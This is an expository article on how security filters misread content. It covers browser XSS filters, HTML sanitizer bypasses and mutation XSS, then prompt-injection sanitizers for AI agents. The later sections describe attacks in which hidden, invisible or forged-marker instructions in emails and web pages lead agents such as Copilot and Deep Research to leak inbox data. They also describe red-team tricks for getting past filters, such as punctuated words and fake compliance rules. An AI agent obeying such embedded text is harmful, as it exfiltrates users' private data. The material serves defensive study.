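Lindsay and Vela Nava's attack depends on what Bates and colleagues call an induced false positive, in which an attacker causes a filter to treat harmless content as an attack. This takes very little skill, since the attacker just copies some of the page's own code into a link to that page. The filter finds the code in both the request and the response and treats it as a reflected script. It can't determine whether the server copied the code from the request or would have sent it anyway.

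An accidental false positive is usually just a nuisance, but Bates and colleagues found that attackers who choose which code the filter damages can do three kinds of harm.

Browser XSS filters could disable code that protected the page. Many sites relied on a "frame-busting" script to stop other sites from displaying their pages in a frame. Without it, an attacker could frame a page, cover most of it up, and trick the visitor into clicking a real button on it, such as one that deletes an account. The attacker could make the filter disable the page's frame-busting script by putting a copy of the script in the page's address.

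A filter's false positive can also let embedded content escape the area assigned to it. Facebook used a style sheet, the code that sets a page's appearance, to keep each application by an outside developer inside a small rectangle. Internet Explorer allowed scripts in style sheets, so its filter checked them too. Bates and colleagues induced a false positive on Facebook's style sheet, which let an application draw over the rest of the page. The application could then show a convincing fake login form at Facebook's real address, even though Facebook had no XSS flaw.

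A browser's parser turns a page's text into a tree of nested elements. The most serious harm a filter can do is change this tree. If the filter alters the text before it is parsed, the parser may build a different tree from the one the page's developers intended, and the browser then reads some of the data as code. Bates and colleagues cite CVE-2009-4074 as an example. Developers would find it very hard to write pages that stay safe however a filter alters them. Google, YouTube and Blogger instead turned the filter off for their own pages by sending a header, an instruction that accompanies a page but isn't part of its text.

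### Deciding after the browser has read the page

Bates and colleagues traced these faults to a single design decision. Internet Explorer's filter worked on the raw text of a page before the parser did, so it had to guess which parts the browser would treat as script. Its guesses were rough. It would flag a script inside a text box, for example, where the browser only displays it. Bates and colleagues also examined two filters for the Firefox browser, NoScript and noXSS, and found bypasses for all three that exploited differences between the filter's guess and the browser's actual reading. (Websites that clean up HTML from their users have a related problem.)

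Their remedy was to put the filter between the parser and the JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs scripts. By then the browser has identified which parts of the page are scripts. The filter compares each script with the request and doesn't pass matching ones to the engine. It doesn't change the page's text, so the rest of the parse tree stays the same.

The XSSAuditor filter was built for WebKit, the software that both Safari and Chrome then used to display pages, and Google turned it on by default in Chrome 4. It had no measurable effect on page load times. By contrast, noXSS, which includes a full JavaScript parser to improve its accuracy, increased load times by 14%.

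With this design, the filter no longer edited the text before parsing, so it didn't change the parse tree. It also kept Facebook's applications inside their rectangles, though partly by luck. WebKit didn't run scripts in style sheets, so the filter had no reason to interfere with the style sheets.

Attackers could still disable protective code by getting the filter to block it. Bates and colleagues accepted this, noting that attackers had other ways to defeat badly written frame-busting scripts, and advised sites to forbid framing with a header instead. The header solves the problem for frame-busting, but a page's security may depend on any of its other scripts. For sites worried about attackers triggering false positives, the filter had an optional mode that replaced the whole page with a blank one. Internet Explorer added the same option in 2010.

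### From neutering to blocking and back

Google changed what Chrome's filter, by then known as the XSS Auditor, did by default:

| Chrome version | Default response to a match | What it let attackers do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 56 (from 2010) | Remove the matching script and show the rest | Disable a script of their choice |
| 57 to 73 (from 2017) | Block the page | Infer some of the page's contents |
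| 74 to 77 (2019) | Remove the matching script and show the rest | Disable a script of their choice, and still infer some contents |
| 78 onwards (2019) | None, because Google had removed the filter | Nothing through the filter, though reflected scripts no longer met any obstacle from it |

Chromium is the open-source project behind Chrome. Its design page, *XSS Auditor*, says that under the original default, an attacker could "snipe" a script from a page by putting a copy of it in the request. In October 2016, Mike West, an engineer on Chrome, proposed blocking by default instead. His *Intent to Ship* (West, 2016) called the original filtering "in some ways the worst of all possible worlds", because a site unaware of the danger could do nothing about it.

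Responses to the proposal included a scan of the million most popular websites, in which about 57,000 sent the header that controls these filters and 93% of those had chosen blocking. Artur Janc of Google wrote that the company had set blocking for almost all its applications for years, and that Internet Explorer's default editing had produced XSS flaws in a few places where the company had forgotten to. West expected little disruption from the change because the test version of Chrome had removed scripts 2,617 times over seven days, on roughly 0.0003% of page views.

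Sources date the switch to blocking by default differently. A researcher quoted in The Daily Swig's *Researcher demonstrates how filter-by-default can introduce further problems for user security* gives 2016, while Chromium's page gives Chrome 57, released in 2017. West's messages explain both dates. Google approved the change in October 2016, but the new error page took longer than expected and missed Chrome 56, so West moved the change to the next version. By 22 March 2017, Palo (2017) was complaining in *SharePoint Script Editor Web Part causing ERR_BLOCKED_BY_XSS_AUDITOR* that Chrome 57 blocked people who added a harmless script to a page in Microsoft's SharePoint. Blocking was already the default in Chrome 57 and made false positives far more noticeable, so PortSwigger's 2019 news report *The age of browser XSS filters is over* gets the order wrong when it attributes the move to blocking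 to false positives in that version.

Blocking also leaked information. Browsers normally prevent one site from reading another site's pages, even when it displays them in a frame. *Information theft attacks abusing browser's XSS filter* (2016), by Takeshi Terada of the Japanese security company MBSD, shows how a filter could undermine that rule. Suppose a page contains a script with a secret four-digit number. The attacker's page loads the victim's page in several frames and adds a copy of that script to each address, with a different guess at the number. When a guess is right, the filter finds the same script in the request and the response, and blocks the frame. Otherwise the frame loads normally. The attacker can learn the number by detecting which frame the browser blocked, without reading any of them.

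Browsers revealed in several ways that they had blocked a page. Terada found in 2014 that Chrome changed the address of a blocked page, which other sites could detect. Gareth Heyes found in 2015 that any site could also detect a block by counting the frames inside a page it displayed, because a blocked page has none. Google could fix the address leak but only partly fix the frame-count leak, because websites rely on that count. According to FortiGuard's *Google Chrome CVE-2017-5045 Cross Site Scripting Vulnerability*, Chrome 57, which made blocking the default, closed another leak of this kind.

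The leak Terada described worked only if the page allowed framing and the secret was near the start of a script and short enough to guess. In 2011 Thomas Stehle had shown that Internet Explorer's filter also leaked through timing, in both editing and blocking modes. The time it took to search a page revealed whether it had found a match, and an attacker could use this to work out a secret one character at a time. Microsoft responded by making the filter match loosely after ten suspicious requests, so that a match no longer confirmed a guess. Terada still considered editing safer against leaks than blocking, because it changes less of the page and so leaves fewer signs for an outsider to detect.

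In 2019, after new research on leaks, Google made Chrome 74 remove scripts by default again. In May, Braun objected in *Chrome switching the XSSAuditor to filter mode re-enables old attack* that any site able to frame another could again choose which of the framed page's scripts ran. The Daily Swig reported that a researcher known as terjanq had already done this in a hacking competition. The target page used a script to validate what visitors submitted. Terjanq couldn't make Chrome disable the validator, which came from the page's own domain, but could make it disable a library that the validator needed. The validator then failed, and terjanq's script ran. The header that Bates and colleagues recommended wouldn't have restored the library, which had nothing to do with frame-busting.

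On 15 July 2019 Google announced that it would remove the Auditor. In *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, Sepez (2019) wrote that bypasses were common, that the filter broke sites, and that it caused leaks Google had found difficult to fix. Sepez also wrote of a suspected attack, "Once detected, there's nothing good to do." Chrome's developers disabled the filter on 5 August and removed it for Chrome 78.

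Terada had described this dilemma three years earlier. A filter in either mode protects a site against its own XSS flaws better than no filter. But editing can create new XSS flaws and blocking can cause leaks, so no setting is right for every site. Terada rated the leaks as generally less serious than XSS, which makes blocking the better choice for a site that must accept one of the two risks.

Rewriting let attackers change what a page did, and blocking let them learn what was on it if they could detect the block from outside. Both attacks also required that the attacker could write part of the request and that the filter treated any match between the request and the page as a sign of attack. Another filter might not share these conditions.

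### How many attacks the filters stopped

The filters' defenders could point to the large number of XSS flaws. In 2008 Ross looked forward to seeing tens of thousands of publicly listed flaws "simply stop working" in Internet Explorer 8. Russ McRee, who worked on security incidents at Microsoft, wrote in *Statistical Validation of the IE8 XSS Filter* that the filter would deter 70% of possible threats. He did not measure this figure but took it from a report that 70% of all website vulnerabilities were XSS, and he counted them all as deterred, although the filter dealt only with reflected XSS.

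Later figures were compiled more carefully. Ross reported in *XSS Trends and Internet Explorer* that the filter applied to 37% of the genuine vulnerabilities reported to Microsoft in the first half of 2012. That is a large share for one feature, given that memory errors, another common type of vulnerability, made up 24% of the same reports. For Chrome's filter, Bates and colleagues took 330 random entries from a public list of XSS flaws, found that 145 were still live, and judged that their design covered 96.5% of these. All 145 were reflected flaws, so the sample suited the filter. The 37% and 96.5% figures also measure how many flaws the filters were meant to cover, not how many attacks they stopped.

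An attacker can test an attack against the filter before using it. In 2014 Lekies, Stock and Johns, in *A tale of the weaknesses of current client-side XSS filtering*, described 17 flaws that let them bypass the Auditor. They used these flaws to automatically generate attacks for 1,602 real XSS vulnerabilities on popular websites. The attacks got past the filter for 75% of the vulnerabilities and on 81% of the vulnerable domains. Some of the attacks never passed through the HTML parser, so a filter placed just behind the parser could not examine them.

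That result is weaker evidence against the Auditor than it seems, because all 1,602 flaws were DOM-based. In this type of XSS, a page's own script handles the attacker's text unsafely inside the browser. The Auditor mainly targeted text that a server reflects, and Lekies and colleagues claim only that their findings are partly relevant to that kind of XSS. The attacks also bypassed the filter rather than exploiting it, so the sites were already vulnerable and the attacks would have worked without a filter.

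Nobody seems to have measured how many real attacks the filters prevented. Chrome's count of 2,617 removed scripts doesn't separate attacks from false matches. Terada thought the filters had prevented some exploitation. Klein argued that an attacker needed two flaws to coincide, which is sensible, at least for attackers who didn't tailor their scripts to the filter. But according to Packt Hub, Vela Nava, then a security engineer at Google, had said by 2018 that the company had found no evidence that the Auditor stopped any XSS. Vela Nava also said the filter made it harder to persuade developers to fix their sites, because the browser told them it had stopped the attack.

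Microsoft made its decision because the Edge team concluded that the filter's drawbacks had long outweighed its benefits. In text/plain's *An Update on the Edge XSS Filter* (2018), Lawrence recalls that the team reached this conclusion while handling a flood of bug reports, after an Edge update that April accidentally made the filter check links within a site and ignore links between sites. Apple's Fulgham (2021), in *Intent to Remove*, came to the same conclusion about WebKit's copy of the Auditor and called its benefit "small (perhaps nonexistent)".

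Both engineers recommended Content Security Policy, a header that lists the scripts a browser may run on a site's pages. Lawrence also recommended cookies that scripts cannot read, and sandboxing, which limits what framed content can do. These measures don't require the browser to recognise an attack, and they leave the page's text as the site sent it.

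## How HTML sanitizers and browsers read the same page differently

A forum or webmail service that displays strangers' bold type, links and tables has to accept some HTML, the markup language of web pages, without accepting scripts. It usually does this with an HTML sanitizer, a program that removes forbidden markup from what strangers send and keeps the rest. The sanitizer handles only untrusted text, so attackers can't trick it into deleting the site's own scripts, as they did with the browser filters. But its output is normally a string that a visitor's browser parses later, and the browser sometimes parses that string differently from the sanitizer.

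If visitors have no reason to add formatting, a site can avoid the problem by encoding everything they write, as Klein and Johns recommend in *Parse Me, Baby, One More Time* (2024). A site that allows harmless markup needs a sanitizer to determine which markup is harmless.

### Two trees from one string

Klein and Johns studied sanitizers that run on a website's server. (This is David Klein of the Technical University of Braunschweig, not the Amit Klein who reviewed Microsoft's filter.) Such a sanitizer goes through a cycle:

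1. Its parser turns the string into a tree of elements.
2. It goes through the tree and removes or changes whatever its rules forbid.
3. It writes the cleaned tree out as a string again, a step called serialization.
4. The site puts this string into a page, and the visitor's browser parses it into a second tree.

A parser differential occurs when a sanitizer and a browser build different trees from the same string. This can be harmful because the sanitizer checks its own tree, but the visitor's browser uses the other one.

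HTML has many parser differentials because browsers almost never reject a faulty page. They repair it and display it anyway, and the rules for repairs are intricate. Klein and Johns give these two harmless examples:

| String | What a simpler parser builds | What the HTML standard requires |
|---|---|---|
| `<table><div><tbody>` | A table containing a box, which contains the table's body | A box, followed by a table containing the table's body |
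| `<div id= <div>` | Two boxes, the first with an empty name | One box with an odd name |

In the first string, the box (a `div`) isn't allowed directly inside a table, so the browser moves it in front of the table. A parser that handles tags strictly in order can't do this, because it has already reported the box as part of the table. The second string lacks quotation marks around the box's name. The HTML standard treats the next few characters as the name, but HtmlRuleSanitizer, one of the sanitizers in the study, parses a second box there.

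Parsing differences can be dangerous when a sanitizer and a browser disagree about whether a stretch of characters is text or markup. Browsers treat the contents of certain elements as plain text, so a script inside them doesn't run. HTML pages can also contain SVG (for drawings) and MathML (for formulas), where some of the same tags follow different rules. If a sanitizer takes a script for plain text and leaves it in, but the browser reads it as markup, the script runs.

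The `noscript` element holds content for visitors whose browsers don't run scripts. Browsers treat its contents as text when scripts are on and as markup when they are off. Most of the sanitizers Klein and Johns tested parsed the element as if scripts were off, although XSS threatens only visitors who have them on. In 2019, Masato Kinugawa used this difference to get past the sanitizer behind Google's search bar. His discovery got a lot of press coverage, but four of the bypasses Klein and Johns found years later had the same cause.

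A weak parser can affect many products at once. *Sanitize Client Side*, from Sonar, a company that sells code-security tools, traces various bypasses in most PHP sanitizers to a single parsing approach. The damage can also go beyond a web page, as when Sonar used a parser differential in the note-taking program Joplin to run arbitrary commands.

### Markup that changes when a browser parses it again

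A single browser can also read the same HTML in different ways. In 2007, Hasegawa found an XSS attack that relied on one browser's mishandling of the backtick character. Heiderich, Schwenk and colleagues (2013) showed in *mXSS Attacks* that this seemingly isolated bug was the first example of a class of attacks, which they named mutation XSS.

These attacks involve `innerHTML`, a property that scripts use to read or replace part of a page as a string. When a script reads the property, the browser converts its tree for that part of the page into a string, and when the script puts the string back, the browser parses it into a new tree. If the string doesn't describe the original tree exactly, text that was inert can become a script in the new one. Heiderich and colleagues found the problem in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Chrome, and stored such attacks in Yahoo! Mail, Zimbra, Roundcube and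 several other products.

A sanitizer that inspected one of these attacks on arrival would have found no script to remove, because the browser had not yet produced it. The browser would have produced the script even without a sanitizer, so the attack bypassed the sanitizer rather than relying on it. Klein and Johns report that browser makers treated the original cases as bugs and fixed them.

The term mXSS later came to include attacks in which the sanitizer does the first parse and the serialization, and the browser does only the second parse. Browser makers can't fix these attacks alone because they don't control the sanitizer's parser. In *mXSS in 2021*, Heiderich (2021) told a security conference why the problem would continue.

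Heiderich also maintains DOMPurify, a widely used JavaScript sanitizer. Heiderich, Späth and Schwenk (2017) argued in *DOMPurify* for sanitizing inside the browser because some content never passes through a server in readable form, for instance because it is encrypted. A sanitizer running in the browser can also use the browser's own parser, which removes most of the differentials described above.

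Using the same browser to sanitize and display a page doesn't remove every parsing difference. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Dompurify package*, a list of DOMPurify's known vulnerabilities, includes a mutation XSS vulnerability from 2020. Writing a parsed tree out as HTML and parsing it again did not always reproduce the original tree. An element could move from HTML into MathML in the process, which attackers could exploit.

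### Twelve million fragments

To find out how common such faults were, Klein and Johns wrote a program called MutaGen. It takes one of three simple, well-known ways to run a script and applies up to 25 random changes, such as adding an opening tag or encoding part of the text. They chose well-known methods because any sanitizer should recognise them, so a failure would point to the parsing rather than a gap in the sanitizer's list of dangerous tags.

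MutaGen generated 12 million different fragments. Klein and Johns passed each one through 11 sanitizers for JavaScript, .NET, PHP, Ruby and Java, using the default settings and, where available, more permissive ones. If the output still contained the test script, they loaded it in Chromium, Firefox and WebKit to see whether the script ran. They also loaded every fragment without sanitizing it.

For each sanitizer, they compared its parse tree with the browsers' trees. They listed the path from the top of each tree to every end point, such as a piece of text or an image. If $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the two sets of paths and $c$ is the set of paths found in both, then

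$$\text{similarity} = \frac{|c|}{|n_1| + |n_2| - |c|}$$

Identical trees score 1. Two trees with four paths each, three of them shared, score $3/(4+4-3) = 0.6$.

| Sanitizer | Platform | Similarity to Chromium's tree | Settings under which the tests found a bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| rgrove/sanitize | Ruby | 0.94 | Permissive only |
| HtmlSanitizer | .NET | 0.90 | Permissive only |
| DOMPurify | JavaScript | 0.87 | Permissive, and default with an older parser |
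| AntiSamy | Java | 0.58 | Both |
| Typo3 html-sanitizer | PHP | 0.52 | Both |
| JSoup | Java | 0.51 | Permissive only |
| google-caja-sanitizer | JavaScript | 0.50 | Default (no others available) |
| sanitize-html | JavaScript | 0.39 | None |
| sanitizer | JavaScript | 0.36 | Default (no others available) |
| loofah | Ruby | 0.22 | None (only default available) |
| HtmlRuleSanitizer | .NET | 0.15 | Both |

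The tests bypassed nine of the 11 sanitizers, six of them with default settings. Klein and Johns' permissive settings allowed far more tags than any real site is likely to, but most of the bypasses needed only one or two of those tags.

The two sanitizers that withstood the attacks were among the worst parsers, but both encode any text they output. When they mistake markup for text, the browser therefore displays the markup instead of running it. According to Klein and Johns, consistent encoding would have stopped 14 of the 16 bypasses they listed.

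Because of that caution, users lose some of their content. All 11 sanitizers made parsing errors that led them to remove or mangle harmless input. As a precaution, sanitize-html deletes everything inside a text box, even if it's harmless. The developers of rgrove/sanitize warn that it doesn't support SVG or MathML, and by default it removes everything it identifies as either. This often includes ordinary HTML, because its parser doesn't detect when a drawing or formula has ended.

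Sanitizers still greatly reduce the number of fragments that run their script, though an attacker needs only one that works. Without a sanitizer, 855,290 of the fragments ran their script. The highest count with one was 52,214, for Typo3's sanitizer with permissive settings.

Klein's slides on the same research, *Parse Me Baby One More Time*, describe a similar fault in hotcrp.com, a site that academic conferences, including several leading security conferences, use to manage paper reviews. All conferences on the site share login data. An attacker could have set up a test conference, lured other users to its page and captured their passwords.

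### When cleaning creates the script

Klein and Johns also found, to their surprise, that of the roughly 11.1 million fragments that ran no script when left alone, 19,843 (about one in 560) ran one after at least one of the sanitizers had processed them.

When DOMPurify runs on a server, it has no browser to parse HTML for it, so its manual recommends a separate library called jsdom. In one case, the parser in jsdom version 19 correctly identified an encoded passage as harmless text, and DOMPurify left it in. But jsdom decoded the passage when it wrote out the cleaned tree, and the browser then parsed the result as markup containing a script. If the site had passed on the original string, the browser would have displayed the passage as text.

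The fault was already fixed in version 20 of jsdom when Klein and Johns went to report it. But updating DOMPurify doesn't update jsdom, and they found projects from Mozilla and Grafana Labs that still used DOMPurify with a vulnerable version of jsdom. Both organisations have since fixed their projects.

Each of these 19,843 fragments contained a test script that would have been inert with the sanitizer switched off, so they count as faults the sanitizer created. That doesn't mean an innocent person might have written them. MutaGen also deliberately produces HTML that is hard to parse, so the rate for ordinary comments and emails must be far lower.

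The fault is also less damaging than the one in Internet Explorer's filter. Attackers used that filter against sites that would have been safe without it. A forum that displays strangers' HTML would be unsafe without a sanitizer, because anyone could post a plain script. An attacker therefore gains from this kind of fault only if some other defence would have stopped the plain script, such as a filter that inspects posts before they reach the sanitizer. Klein makes this point about DOMPurify, warning in slides that sanitizers can help attackers get past other security measures.

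### DOMPurify's faults in 2026

DOMPurify's developers have had more than a decade to learn from such attacks, and they still publish fixes regularly. Three of this year's vulnerabilities concern what happens between cleaning and display:

| Vulnerability | Class of fault | Severity, out of 10 | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-0540 (March) | A check on the output omits five elements whose contents browsers treat as text | 5.3, medium | 2.5.9 and 3.3.2 |
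| CVE-2026-65914 (July) | Output becomes dangerous when a site puts it inside one of several special elements | 5.3, medium | 3.3.2 |
| CVE-2026-41239 (April) | The sanitizer removes template code from one form of output but not from another | 6.8, medium (on an older scale) | 3.4.0 |

The first two entries seem to describe much the same problem. GitLab's *CVE-2026-0540* (2026) and OSV's *GHSA-h8r8-wccr-v5f2* (2026), the advisory behind the second entry, both link to a report by the security company Fluid Attacks. (OSV is a public database of flaws in open-source software.) In both, DOMPurify cleans a string assuming the browser will parse it as ordinary HTML, but the site then puts the string inside an element with different parsing rules. Characters that were only part of an image's description can now end that element early, and the browser reads whatever follows as markup. This is a bypass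 because the unsanitized string would have had the same effect.

Who should have prevented it is debatable. The entry for CVE-2026-0540 describes a gap in DOMPurify's own check, which was supposed to cover such elements. The advisory behind CVE-2026-65914 faults the site's design and warns that "Sanitization is not a universal guarantee across all future parsing contexts." It advises developers to sanitize content as close as possible to where they insert it, and not to wrap the result in more HTML.

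A deletion created the third vulnerability. Some sites use frameworks such as Vue 2, which search a page's text for expressions between special characters and run them as code. DOMPurify has an option to remove these expressions. According to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-41239*, this option checks each piece of text separately, then checks the finished string. If a developer asked for the result as a tree instead, DOMPurify returned it before the second check.

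DOMPurify deletes forbidden elements but keeps the text around them. An attacker could therefore split an expression into harmless pieces with forbidden elements between them. DOMPurify's first pass found nothing, the deletions brought the pieces together, and Vue 2 ran the complete expression. Without DOMPurify, the elements would have kept the pieces apart. The fix joins neighbouring pieces of text before checking the tree.

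GitLab's list has two later entries for the same option. After the repair, expressions still survived inside a template element, a part of the page that browsers store for later use. DOMPurify's developers extended the check to these elements, and a researcher then found that the check still didn't cover certain hidden subtrees attached to the page. By November the list had 21 entries for 2026, some for incomplete earlier fixes. Many affect only sites that use particular options, and the number of entries is weak evidence of how often attackers succeeded.

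Changes to HTML can also lead to sanitizer bypasses. According to DOMPurify's release notes, version 3.4.4 added support for a new HTML element, which opened a bypass that the developers closed in May with version 3.4.5. Klein and Johns point out that server-side sanitizers are especially likely to fall behind the HTML standard because somebody has to install each update by hand.

### Edits after cleaning

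A site can also undo a sanitizer's work by editing the sanitized HTML. Sonar's *mXSS Explained* calls this desanitization and warns that any small change to the markup may alter how a browser parses it. Sonar has found such vulnerabilities in various applications.

A site might sanitize a comment properly and then shorten it to 200 characters for a preview. If the cut falls in the middle of a tag, the browser treats the next part of the page as a continuation of that tag. The preview code may look too trivial to need a security review, and its author may never have heard of the sanitizer. Even a perfect sanitizer wouldn't prevent this, because the cut happens after it runs. The developer has to sanitize after all other edits.

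### Cleaning the tree the browser will use

All these problems come from differences between the sanitizer's tree and the one the browser finally builds. Browser makers have now introduced the Sanitizer API, a set of built-in functions that needs only one tree. With a library such as DOMPurify, a developer typically passes in a string, gets a clean string back, and assigns it to `innerHTML`, which makes the browser parse it again. The Sanitizer API has no function that takes a string and returns a clean one. Braun explains in *Why the Sanitizer API is just setHTML()* that the API's core is a single method, `setHTML()`, which a developer calls on the element that will hold the content. The browser parses the string once, according to the rules for that element, removes the forbidden parts from the tree, and inserts the same tree into the page.

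The Sanitizer API's designers wanted to eliminate the double parsing and make the context clear, according to web.dev's *Safe DOM manipulation with the Sanitizer API*. Klein and Johns add that the designers left out a string-to-string function because they considered it generally unsafe. Chrome's XSS Auditor had also worked on the browser's own parse tree, but it relied on guesses about which scripts came from an attacker, whereas a developer who calls `setHTML()` has already identified the untrusted content.

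`setHTML()` also deals with differences between browsers. Klein and Johns found that Firefox stayed in SVG mode at a point where the HTML standard required it to return to HTML, so a script that Chromium treated as plain text ran in Firefox. A sanitizer on a server could follow the standard and still leave Firefox users exposed. With `setHTML()`, the browser that displays the content also parses it for cleaning, so any parser oddity affects both steps. Browsers also update automatically, which should keep the sanitizer current with changes to HTML.

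Firefox was the first browser to ship the API, as Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML* announced. Web Platform DX's *Sanitizer API* dates that release, Firefox 148, to 24 February 2026. Chrome and Edge have supported the API since version 146. As of August, Safari didn't, so sites still need a library for Safari visitors. Safari does support the similarly named `setHTMLUnsafe()`, but that method doesn't remove scripts unless the developer configures it to.

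The API doesn't help a server, which can only send a page to the browser as text. Klein and Johns conclude that a server-side sanitizer can't be both accurate and secure, because it runs without information about which browser will parse its output, in which mode, or exactly where on the page. They also expect ordinary programming errors in any sanitizer, and advise sites to add a strict Content Security Policy so that a script that gets through still won't run. Most sites have found such a policy hard to introduce, partly because they use third-party code that relies on scripts written directly into the page.

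Other programs may also read the page after the browser has parsed it. In CVE-2026-41239, DOMPurify returned a tree, as the new API's design would suggest, but Vue 2 turned the tree back into text and searched that text for code. A clean tree is safe only for a program that uses the tree directly. The language model in an AI agent reads a sequence of tokens instead, so a clean tree may not be safe for it.

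## How injected text gets past an agent sanitizer

The HTML standard defines how a browser should parse a string, so when a sanitizer and a browser build different trees, developers can usually tell which one is wrong and fix it. No such standard exists for how a language model should interpret an email, so there is no official reading to compare with the sanitizer's. The model's interpretation depends on its training, everything else in its context and, partly, chance.

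A sanitizer and an agent can still read the same text differently, and some published bypasses come from such differences. In others, the sanitizer read the text much as the agent did but left the injection in. A bypass is a true differential if the sanitizer would have removed the injection had it read the text exactly as the agent did, and a plain miss if it would have left the injection in anyway. Telling them apart takes some judgement, because nobody can compare two models' readings directly, the way Klein and Johns compared parse trees. Developers can fix a differential by bringing the two readings closer together, but that won't fix a plain miss.

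### One model, two readings

For HTML, the best remedy was to sanitize with the same parser that displays the page. The equivalent for an agent would be to use the agent's own model as the filter. That doesn't guarantee that the filter and the agent will interpret a text the same way, because a model's response also depends on the surrounding prompt.

The defence MELON runs the agent's model twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise the tool outputs. If the model makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the tool outputs rather than the user, so MELON flags an injection. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked MELON with a program that repeatedly rewrote injections and kept the ones that worked best. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, 76% of attacks succeeded even though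 the program had no information about the defence. When given a full description of MELON, the program found injections that took effect only in the normal run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

This is a true differential, although both readers were the same model. It resembles the DOMPurify flaws in which a string was safe in one part of a page and dangerous in another. MELON is a detector, but some sanitizers also depend on a trial run. PISanitizer has a separate model follow any instructions in the text, and Yu and colleagues' second module checks whether the text makes the model call a tool. In both, the trial prompt differs from the agent's prompt.

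### What people see and what the agent reads

Some characters take up no space on a screen, but software still processes them. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office work. An attacker's email made Copilot search the user's inbox and put what it found into a link, written in invisible characters. Clicking the link sent the data to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

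In that case, a person and a program read the text differently, and no sanitizer was involved. Invisible characters would matter for a sanitizer if its model ignored them but the agent's model processed them.

The Copilot case also concerns text the agent writes rather than text it reads. The program that displays the agent's answer has a fixed syntax, so a guardrail that edited the answer would face the old HTML problem again. EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in the same product, also leaked data through the agent's output. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an attacker's email could, without any action by the user, make Copilot collect data from outside that email and encode it in a request the attacker could observe. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, fixed it, and reported no known use of it against customers. The paper's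 account doesn't describe a filter misreading anything, so it isn't evidence of a differential.

Converting HTML to plain text creates another gap between what people see and what agents read. A mail program applies an email's styling, which can make words invisible, while a simple conversion drops the styling and keeps the words. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* covers ShadowLeak, an attack in which an email contained visually hidden instructions for ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to find sensitive messages in the user's inbox and send them to the attacker's web address. OpenAI fixed this in August 2025. Sanitizing after the conversion is safer than sanitizing before it, because the sanitizer then receives the same hidden words as the agent, which it may not if it works on the original HTML.

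Sanitizers that work well on other benchmarks can also fail on web pages. In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested three of the rewriting defences on 84 pages from WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web agents. Attacks succeeded in 37% of cases with no defence, 38% with PISanitizer and 37% with PromptArmor. DataFilter lowered the rate to 27%, but the share of pages on which the model still did the user's task fell from 62% to 6%. On AgentDojo, the same three defences cut attack success from 42% to between 6% and 8%. It's unclear whether the format of the pages or the wording of the attacks explains the difference.

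### Imitation turns in a conversation

A chat model receives a conversation as one string, with special markers showing where each speaker's turn begins. If a web page contains convincing fake markers, the model may take the text after them as a new message from the user or the developer. The ChatInject attack relies on this.

*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) tests ChatInject on an agent running the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 24.5% of AgentDojo's workspace cases and 64.8% of its Slack cases. The paper's defence, also called SPILLWAY, includes a sanitizer that removes forged markers and the text they enclose, using fixed rules without a model. With SPILLWAY in place, none of the 665 attacks succeeded.

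That zero isn't due to the sanitizer alone, because SPILLWAY also checks where each action would send money or data. The utility figures are better evidence of the sanitizer's effect. Under attack, the undefended agent completed 5.2% of workspace tasks and 9.5% of Slack tasks; with SPILLWAY, it completed 42.1% and 33.3%. With ROPE, a rival defence that checks actions but doesn't change the text, it completed about 16% in both settings. ROPE blocked most of the attacker's actions, but the agent still read the forged message and neglected the user's task.

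Of the disagreements described here, forged markers are the closest to an HTML parser differential. The model's developer defines the syntax of chat markers, and a filter that mistakes a forged marker for ordinary text gets the structure of the conversation wrong. Because markers have a defined syntax, fixed rules can work on them even when they fail on ordinary language. The rules have to match the model, so anyone who switches to a model with different markers may need new rules.

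### The red-team study of CommandSans

Das and colleagues asked expert attackers to get past the plain version of CommandSans, which deletes instructions to AI systems token by token. The target was an email agent that could search, read and send messages. Each attacker could put one email in the agent's inbox. The agent then received a fixed request to summarise the emails about the bank UBS. An attack succeeded if the agent sent the summary to a particular outside address, or sent a prescribed message to another address.

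The attackers had a full description of the agent and the source code, but not the filter's trained weights. After each attempt, they saw a score, the agent's steps and exactly which words CommandSans had removed. They could also switch the filter off to check that an email worked without it. Few attackers would get such detailed feedback from a real company's email system.

| Defence | Attack success | User's task completed | Attacks the user could not have noticed |
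|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.37% | 98.03% | 31.15% |
| CommandSans, plain | 2.82% | 99.72% | 20.00% |
| CommandSans, extended | 1.69% | 99.44% | 50.00% |

Das and colleagues report 360 submissions, but their percentages fit a total of 355, with 122, 10 and 6 successful attacks against the three versions. The shared total suggests that they ran the same emails against each version. They trained the extended version only after the challenge, so participants had no chance to adapt their attacks to it, and its 1.69% attack success rate is a weaker result than it looks.

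The successful attackers used two strategies. The first was to put punctuation inside the words of an instruction, which changes how a model divides them into tokens. The small model in CommandSans then missed the instruction, but the agent's much larger model could still follow it. CommandSans would probably have deleted the same instruction with its words intact, so this is a true differential between the two models. Retraining the small model on text with random characters scattered through it stopped all the variants that had worked. The two models still divide text differently, but the small one has now been trained on broken words.

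The second strategy, used in a single email, was to present the attacker's goal as a third party's compliance rules instead of a direct command. The email got past both versions. Das and colleagues concede that this is a limitation of any filter that looks for instructions. They put such attacks at "1%" of attempts, but their appendix gives "<1%", and one in 360 is about 0.3%. The low rate is only limited reassurance, because an attacker can resend an email that works.

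CommandSans received the injected words intact but failed to classify them as an instruction. The email openly addressed the email agent and described its own contents as an instruction, so it is not a pure example of an injection without instructions, and a better-trained filter of the same kind might have caught it.

One email can't account for all six successes against the extended version. If retraining stopped all the broken-word attacks that had worked, the other five successes are unexplained. They might be emails that had failed against the plain version, or the agent may have behaved differently when Das and colleagues reran the test.

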